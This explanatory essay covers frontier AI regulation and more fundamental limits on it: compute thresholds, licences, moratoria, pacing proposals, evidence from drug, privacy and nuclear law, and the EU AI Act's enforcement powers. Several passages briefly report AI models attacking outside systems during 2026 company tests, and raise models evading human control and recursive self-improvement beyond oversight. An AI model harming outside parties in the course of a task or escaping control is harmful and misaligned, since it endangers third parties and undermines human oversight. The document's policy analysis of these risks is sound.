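# Regulating AI or constraining it more fundamentally: what rules can do to slow AI development, and where they fall short

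## What regulation is, and what a more fundamental constraint would be

AI regulation is the set of legal rules that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores loans. A narrower debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Governments have begun to set conditions for these companies. Critics argue that conditions cannot contain the risks, and that the law should slow or stop AI development, or build limits into the hardware and the AI systems themselves.

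*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the paper's proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The stage at which a law applies to a model therefore matters as much as how strict the law is.

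### From pretraining to release

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) until it predicts well what comes next. Anderljung and colleagues noted that this simple process produces surprisingly broad abilities. It is also the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Legislators can therefore regulate a specific, expensive project with a planned start date. That date can be moved, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed when it voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January.

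The standard measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Engineers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is the speed of a chip, but in AI law the figure is a total. A common approximation for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly under the 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

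A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Thresholds are attractive because a company can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, but can learn what the model can do only later. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, though. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as an initial way to identify the models that matter, but warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, has suggested applying the law to companies instead, for instance those whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes some amount. Such a law could also cover hazards that depend little on any one model's properties, such as the mishandling of algorithmic secrets or sabotage of safety systems by an insider.

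Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks may include writing and running programs, so a model at this stage can already act on computers as well as produce text. Testing overlaps with this training. Staff and outside evaluators probe for dangerous abilities and try to break the model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* describes such tests as important but deficient, and urges policymakers to look at earlier phases.

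In the summer of 2026, AI development and testing proved hazardous even before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so a law that took effect only at release would not have applied.

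A company can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. One important use of this internal deployment is writing software for further AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The figure is self-reported, and code volume is a loose measure of research progress.

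Still, the practice points towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It is called "full" when no human takes part. If each generation is better at designing the next, progress could accelerate while people understand less and less of how the newest systems were developed. Anthropic itself says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Others are doubtful. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thinks the big companies have boarded a "hype train". The idea is awkward for lawmakers because several generations could be developed inside one company without any being released.

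Companies usually release a model through a chatbot, or through an interface that lets other firms' software query it. They keep control of the weights (the model's parameters), so they can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it, and a government can order them to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter them, and no authority can recall the copies. A law meant to stop such a model from spreading has to act before publication.

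Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the law must cover development, deployment and the period afterwards, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread fast.

### Conditions and limits

Regulation means legal rules that allow an activity on conditions, backed by an authority that supervises and penalises. Aviation and medicines are the usual models. Anderljung and colleagues considered conditions ranging from registration and reporting to licences for release, and potentially for development. Even under the strictest of these, a company that meets the conditions may go ahead. Regulation does not by itself determine how fast the whole field moves or how capable its products become.

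A fundamental constraint is a limit that applies whether or not a developer can show that its model is safe. People use this and similar terms for measures that work in quite different ways.

The most direct constraint is to limit or prohibit the activity. A moratorium halts it for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. A cap leaves it lawful up to some level of computation or capability. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self improvement* gives better security around biological laboratories as one example of what the extra time could allow. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls all of these "capability restraint" and distinguishes them from safety progress and risk evaluation.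 A conditional rule relies heavily on risk evaluation, since someone has to judge whether the developer has met the conditions. A halt requires no such judgement about each model, although someone still has to judge that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

A government can instead control the physical inputs: advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the data centres that house them. Export controls already do some of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Such controls affect developers who would never seek an American regulator's approval, but they also restrict harmless uses of the same chips.

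The remaining approach is to build the limit into the system. A manufacturer might design chips that will not run in very large clusters without authorisation, or a developer might build AI that lacks some ability, such as the ability to pursue long projects on its own. Such limits are meant to make compliance depend less on inspectors and on the good faith of whoever holds the equipment. Whether anyone can build limits that a determined owner cannot remove is a technical question.

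In practice these measures depend on one another. An authority that forbids large training runs needs to know where the chips are, and manufacturers are unlikely to fit locks to their products unless a law or a large customer requires it.

### Four rules compared

The possible rules are easier to tell apart by who bears the burden of proof and what happens if no one involved acts than by their labels.

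| Rule | Who must prove what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety plan | The developer need not prove that the model is safe; the regulator has to show that the plan is missing or that the company broke the law's terms | The model goes ahead |
| Licence needed before release | The developer has to satisfy an authority that the model meets a safety standard | The model stays unreleased, though the company may still use it internally |
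| 90-day wait before a new model may help build the next | Nobody has to prove safety; the regulator has to show that the company used the model too early | The wait runs out and the company may use the model |
| Ban on training above a set size | No proof of safety earns an exception; the state has to show that a run exceeded the limit | The ban stays in force |

Requiring a developer to publish a plan and requiring it to get a licence are both regulation, but only the licence stops the developer if the regulator does nothing. American drug law has used both defaults. Under the 1938 statute, a new medicine could go on sale after a set period unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962, the maker has had to wait for approval. AI law could use either default, and a law that sounds like licensing may actually allow a model to go ahead when the agency is too short of staff to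 object in time.

The duty to publish is useful mainly because outsiders can compare the plan with what the company does. A company that follows only the letter of the rule can defeat much of that purpose. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about risk reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks any of the large developers could game the reports if it chose to, in which case readers could at most notice.

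The effect of a licence depends on the standard a company must meet to get one. If the authority accepts whatever companies submit, the licence is only a formality. If it demands evidence that no developer can yet produce, the licence amounts to a moratorium on release, and extending it to training would make it very like a general halt "until it is safe". A strict licence can therefore have the same effect as a conditional moratorium. But under a licence, a company may submit its own evidence at any time and ask for a decision on its own model, while a moratorium ends for everyone together.

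The waiting period limits pace directly, because good test results do not shorten it, but the version that Amodei (2026) put forward in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would still require some case-by-case judgement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days during which a much more capable model could not help to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Someone would have to decide what counts as "much more capable" and which research is really safety work, and a company that wanted the exemption would presumably have to justify it.

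The training ban is the easiest of the four to state, but a limit in FLOP restricts only the amount of computation in a run. As methods improve, the same computation yields a more capable model, so lawmakers would have to lower the limit from time to time to hold capability steady. Amodei prefers to avoid compute caps. He would let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is regulation by definition because it sets a condition, but it could also stop the leading companies all at once if safety research lagged. It is therefore a borderline case, and there is little to gain from classifying it as one or the other.

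### The main positions in late 2026

Some people think existing law is enough, with courts and established regulators dealing with harms while society adapts. Others think regulation can work if it is strong enough, with mandatory safety tests and an expert agency able to enforce them. A third group, including Amodei, thinks the pace of development itself must be limited, though he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Others, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, want development to halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities.

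Some positions are hard to classify. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate competently later, which leaves largely open how severe the eventual rules should be. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom, yet his administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

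The question is pressing now partly because of what happened inside the companies. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, when the companies' experiments also led to attacks on outside organisations. On 30 November he published his outline for a law, and the same day OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. There is some reason for caution about both proposals, since each company has a commercial interest in the form the rules take, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days earlier. But proposals to limit capability now come from the firms building it as well as from their critics. The Congress that would have to act on them is also about to change, with Democrats taking control of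 both houses in January 2027, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

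## How regulation slows a technology

Few laws are meant to slow a technology. Most aim at safety, privacy or fair dealing, and any slowing is a side effect. That effect can be large, though, and ordinary regulation is easier to pass than a cap or a moratorium. People who want slower AI development might therefore hope that regulation will slow it indirectly, and people who expect great benefits from AI fear that it will. How much regulation slows development depends largely on which part of the work it delays.

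### How rules hold an industry back

When a law requires permission, a finished product must wait for an authority's decision while the company keeps paying staff and interest. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the average wait for a new medicine at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though they admit the data were crude.

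Complying with a rule costs money even when the rule imposes no waiting period. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, surveyed 650 German app developers about the law. 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens and 48 per cent of additional costs. One in seven had taken an app off the market, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the effect.

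Uncertainty about what a rule requires adds to the burden of complying with it. Over a third of the developers said they did not know the law's details well enough, and one had withdrawn several small apps partly because the law was unclear. A company unsure of the law may wait for guidance or stay well within what is permitted, so a vague rule can hold back more than legislators intended.

All of this discourages newcomers. In the model that Janßen and colleagues use, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, r, exceeds the cost of development. Suppose regulation raises that cost from C₀ to C₁ and cuts revenue by Δ. The condition for launching changes from

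r > C₀ to r > C₁ + Δ

and projects with an expected revenue between the two values never start. Established firms may gain from this. Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, describes the argument that industries sometimes seek regulation because it keeps competitors out and raises their own profits, which is a form of regulatory capture.

Investment can also move to places with lighter rules. Grabowski and colleagues, citing earlier work by two of them, note that after Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, companies introduced a growing share of US-discovered drugs first or only in Britain. This looks like a slowdown in the country with stricter rules, but part of the activity has just moved abroad, which does little good if the danger crosses borders.

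### A delay or a lower rate

An approval queue mostly delays products, so the same ones arrive in the same order, but later. Losing research money or new firms can slow progress itself, so that each year the technology falls further behind where it would have been. The difference is easy to miss from outside because in both cases the public has worse products than it would otherwise have had.

Suppose that the length of task a frontier model can complete doubles every four months, and that a law makes developers hold each new model for six months before releasing it. If L(t) is the task length that the developer's newest model can manage after t months, then

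L(t) = L(0) × 2^(t/4)

The public has the model from six months earlier, so the developer is ahead by a factor of

L(t) / L(t − 6) = 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

When the public can use a model that manages ten-hour tasks, the company already has one that manages tasks of about 28 hours. This 2.8-fold gap remains for as long as the hold and the trend last. The public gets nothing new for the first six months and then sees progress at the old speed, while development inside the company continues as before.

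A rule that lengthened the doubling time from four months to six would work differently. The table gives task lengths as multiples of what the developer's best model can do today.

| Months from now | Developer, with or without a six-month hold | Public, under the hold | Developer and public, if doubling takes six months and there is no hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 23 | 16 |
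| 36 | 512 | 181 | 64 |

The hold restricts the public more than the slower rate does for the first 18 months, and less after that. Only the slower rate restricts the developer.

A six-month hold on release does not protect against several of the most serious risks, which arise before release. A thief can steal a model's weights from the company's servers, a model can attack outside systems during a test, as happened in the summer of 2026, and staff can use a model to build its successor. The hold also lengthens the time during which only the company can examine its most powerful system. It is more useful against misuse by customers, since software firms, for example, could use the six months to fix weaknesses that the new model can find.

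The newsletter ChinaTalk also distinguishes delay from rate, and does not count longer holds as pacing. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months already, so a statutory hold would make a difference only if it lasted longer than the companies' own. But a hold can also affect the rate of development, because it postpones the revenue that pays for the next training run and deprives competitors of new models to learn from. It could therefore slow the firms that follow the leader more than the leader itself.

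### Evidence from medicines, apps and reactors

The best-studied case is the American drug law of 1962. It ended approval by default, required companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over trials in humans. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 medicines with previously unsold chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The average was 17.0 a year from 1963 to 1966 and 15.3 from 1967 to 1970. This suggests a lower rate of introduction and not just a delay, because the number should have recovered once the delayed drugs had passed review.

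To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He used it to predict about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. But this method also attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues list several candidates: researchers may have used up the easier discoveries, better toxicology may have made testing more expensive in any case, and the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe deformities in babies, may have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law.

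Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from these other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which began requiring formal proof that drugs worked only in 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They assumed that without the law, American productivity would have declined at the British rate of 15 per cent a year. They estimated that the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, depending on the version of their statistical model. This effect accounts for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

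This is better evidence than Peltzman's projection, and it may well be an underestimate, because Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat and British firms developed drugs with the American market in mind. But the study had only two years of British data from before the change, and the two countries could have diverged for other reasons. It also measures the cost of a new drug, not its value to patients. Neither paper is enough to judge whether the law was worth having, since Peltzman left its safety effects for separate treatment.

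The evidence on the GDPR is more recent and more disputed. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when the law took effect, and the number available fell by about a third in a year. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. The apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of total usage, so the drop in new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which implies that developers could not tell in advance which projects would succeed.

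Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers left Google's store, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from six countries outside the EU. The researchers take this as a sign of the law's worldwide reach, though one would also expect it if the GDPR was not the main cause. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes the departures to Google, which was clearing outdated apps from its store for the first time. The store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day almost two months before the law applied, while the total in Apple's store changed far less. This seriously weakens the case that the GDPR caused the departures. The fall in arrivals is stronger evidence of the law's effect because it also occurred in Apple's store, which Google's purge could not have affected. But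 that fall began before the law applied, perhaps because developers were anticipating the new rules or because a ten-year-old market was filling up.

The comparison is clearer for investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law. European firms did worse in both the number of deals and the money raised, and new firms and those that worked with data suffered most. The size of the effect is less certain. DCI, a research body that helped fund the work, reported 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month and 33.8 per cent less money per deal, while the trade publication AdExchanger reported that investment fell 36 per cent.

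Such a comparison can exaggerate the loss to the world. If an investor backs a firm in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two while the total stays the same. There is some sign that investment shifted this way. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that after the GDPR, American investors less often led European deals or funded them alone. The 2021 study covers less than a year under the law, which is too short to show whether the effect lasted.

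Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation brought close to a halt. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, where builders should have learned from experience. For one common design, indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

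The think tank IFP attributes the rising labour costs of nuclear construction largely to growing regulation. A 1988 government cost review supports part of this, describing crews who redid work because requirements had changed during construction. But it also mentions poor lead times and low morale, and the accounts don't separate supervisors' pay for delays caused by new safety rules from their pay for delays caused by bad planning. Eash-Gates and colleagues conclude that safety rules explain only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990, which suggests that long construction times are not inevitable, although independent cost figures from those countries are scarce.

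### What has happened with AI

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

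The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the ban affected programmers. In their first working paper, in 2023, they reported that the output of Italian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that more Italians used tools to get around the block. With a larger sample, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. These results are little evidence of what a longer or stricter ban would do, because this one lasted only four weeks and many people could evade it.

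Delayed launches have been more common than bans. Google opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries in May 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, having paused over a dispute about training on Europeans' posts. Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for a late product, and translation or commercial priorities may explain some of the wait. These delays kept people in the EU from using the products for a time, but there is no good evidence that they slowed the training of the companies' next models.

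### Acting early or late

Deciding when to regulate a technology was a problem long before AI became a political issue. David Collingridge described the problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change its course easily but does not yet know which harms will follow. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is expensive and slow.

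Frontier AI is an awkward case of the Collingridge dilemma because a model's abilities become clear only after training has begun, and nobody can recall published weights. Collingridge advised choosing reversible decisions and keeping options open, because foresight would always be poor.

Slowing a technology can ease the dilemma by giving people more time to learn while they still have some control, but only if they use that time to learn. With more time, they could learn more from studying existing models. But some dangers may not appear until someone builds a more capable system. In that case, a delay postpones the discovery and leaves people no better prepared, unless they have used the delay to improve security or the law.

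### A cost or a benefit

Economists have usually treated regulatory delay as a harm to minimise. Peltzman calculated that the 1962 law harmed consumers, on balance, as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases would have, because they lost far more in useful medicines than they saved by not buying useless ones. *Peltzman Revisited* updates the argument with the Covid vaccines and finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had very large net benefits. On this view, AI regulation should be quick and predictable, and anyone who wants to slow an AI system that might help to cure a disease has to take into account the patients who would wait longer for treatment.

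Others regard the delay as a benefit. The FDA, for example, kept thalidomide off the American market under the older and weaker law, while the drug harmed families in Europe. If the main danger of AI is that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them, slower growth is valuable in itself and worth losses like those Peltzman counted. The two views are compatible in principle. Most AI products resemble ordinary medicines, in that a late arrival does measurable harm and a bad product can usually be withdrawn. A system that escaped human control could not be withdrawn, so the case for delaying it is much stronger.

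There is little evidence that the side effects of regulation fall mainly on the dangerous activity. Grabowski and colleagues report that, on the expert ratings Peltzman collected, the share of new drugs that were ineffective was below 10 per cent both before and after the 1962 law. The law apparently cut useful drugs along with useless ones, although these ratings do not show how many unsafe drugs it deterred. The GDPR was somewhat more selective. Of the apps that asked for sensitive data, 29.7 per cent left the store within a quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of those that asked for none. But the second group was much less of a privacy problem, and its apps still left at several times the store's usual rate, though Google's purge was no doubt responsible for some of those exits.

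General rules on AI could slow harmless uses considerably while leaving the pace of frontier development almost unchanged. Compliance costs of two million dollars might put a start-up that makes scheduling software for dentists out of business, while a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run would hardly notice them. Rules on products also apply at the point of sale, so they cover the start-up's whole business but reach a frontier developer after it has finished the work that worries people most.

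A law might slow frontier development without slowing adoption, at least for a time. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI firm Savvi AI, argues that most business customers do not use the most advanced models. If she is right, a slowdown confined to the frontier would affect them little at first. It would affect them more later, because this year's most advanced model is often next year's cheap one. Scientists who need the best systems would feel the loss sooner. To slow development without slowing adoption, a law would have to restrict training or a company's own use of its models, as the proposed waiting periods on self-improvement would.

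## The EU AI Act: what it requires and when it can stop a model

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages up to 2028. It applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Legislators modelled it on European product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts, so most of its duties depend on a company placing a product on the market. This suits frontier AI poorly, because companies can train, test and internally deploy a model before they sell it.

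Most of the Act governs AI systems according to their use, while a separate chapter governs general-purpose models themselves. That chapter matters more for the pace of frontier development, but the outright bans are in the rules on uses.

### Rules for particular uses

The Act bans a short list of practices. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions bans on systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them. These bans are fundamental constraints in a small way, because a company generally cannot get an exemption by showing that its product is safe. But they limit how AI is used, so a developer can obey all of them and still train as capable a model as it likes.

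The newest ban, which started on 2 December 2026, covers the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that people can complain to an authority or enforce the ban directly in court. The Commission's guidelines on how the bans apply are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

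The Act allows high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, only if they meet certain conditions. The provider (the company that develops and markets the system) must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. National authorities can check afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, if documents or safety markings are missing, the authority sets a deadline for the provider to fix the problem, and restricts the system or takes it off the market if the provider misses it.

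None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. The duties will now apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same package introduced the ban on intimate deepfakes.

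The remaining rules on uses concern transparency. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, users who publish deepfakes must label them, and providers must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. There are exceptions for "obvious" interactions with AI and for evidently artistic or satirical work. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher interviewed in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), doubts that labels do enough, because a chatbot can persuade even people who know what it is.

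| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on intimate deepfake tools; marking duty for systems that were already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems |
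| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

### Which models pose systemic risk

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are mainly paperwork. The demanding duties apply only to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

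A model belongs in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Since nobody can measure those directly, the Act presumes them when the total computation used in training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On the approximation from the first section, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that figure during pretraining after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.67 × 10^13 tokens

or about 16.7 trillion. With the 15 trillion tokens of the earlier example, it would stay just under the line at first. But the total is cumulative and includes later training meant to improve the model, so reinforcement learning that added another 11 per cent or so would take it over.

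A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. Training takes a lot of planning, so a provider should know this in advance, according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles), cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

A provider may contest the presumption, but must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the computation threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who can issue one by simple majority (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The category therefore doesn't depend entirely on the threshold, which the EU will have to adjust as algorithms and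 hardware improve, according to the recitals.

The Act allows companies to train models with more than 10^25 FLOP without permission, but those that do owe extra duties to the Commission. The ban on large training runs described earlier also uses a threshold measured in FLOP, but it prohibits runs above that threshold.

### From duties to steps

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

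The wording leaves a great deal open, including how many tests are enough and how much risk may remain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to answer these questions. Signing the Code is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

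A company that follows the safety and security chapter first writes a framework. For each kind of risk, the framework defines levels of danger, usually by what a model can do, and states which levels the company considers unacceptable. The company then tests each new model against these levels and adds safeguards where needed. It commits to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It also protects the model's weights against theft and sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

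After release, the company must monitor the model and report incidents by fixed deadlines. For example, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that the model may have been involved, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

The commitment to stop is the closest the European rules come to halting a model during development, but the company decides where the unacceptable level lies and whether the model has reached it. In an open letter in November 2026, several campaign groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

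Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. Soares reports that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign at all. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories and has warned other companies to expect more questions, in greater detail.

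In the terms of the first section, this is much closer to a duty to publish a safety plan than to a licence, although the plan goes to a regulator with power to act on it. The AI Office receives the company's report but does not have to approve it, so the model can go on sale unless the office intervenes.

### What the Commission can do

For its first year, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models imposed duties but no penalties for breaching them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* shows how weak this left the Commission in May 2026. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic it still had no access to Mythos, the model that had set off the debate about AI and cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had been able to test Mythos directly.

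Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel providers to cooperate. It still describes informal "compliance dialogues" as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Christoph lists those powers in the order he expects the AI Office to use them.

The European Commission can begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can request measures from the provider. The Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds: complying with the basic duties; mitigating a systemic risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it; and restricting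 the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The article mentions a prior evaluation only in connection with mitigation. Read literally, it therefore lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model that the Commission has not evaluated, provided that withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". The company would challenge the request if the Commission had no technical findings of its own, and the principle that EU measures must be proportionate would help the company's case.

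Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This could quickly bring real changes to a company's testing or security, but it could also produce promises too vague to enforce, a risk Christoph himself raises.

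The penalty for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, or for ignoring a requested measure, is a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the percentage is what counts. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. On that unaudited figure the largest possible fine would be

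0.03 × $70 billion = $2.1 billion

or about 11 days of revenue. The actual limit would be lower, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and OpenAI has been growing quickly. Christoph calculates that the same percentage would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the fine weighs more on a conglomerate with a large advertising business than on a company that mainly sells AI.

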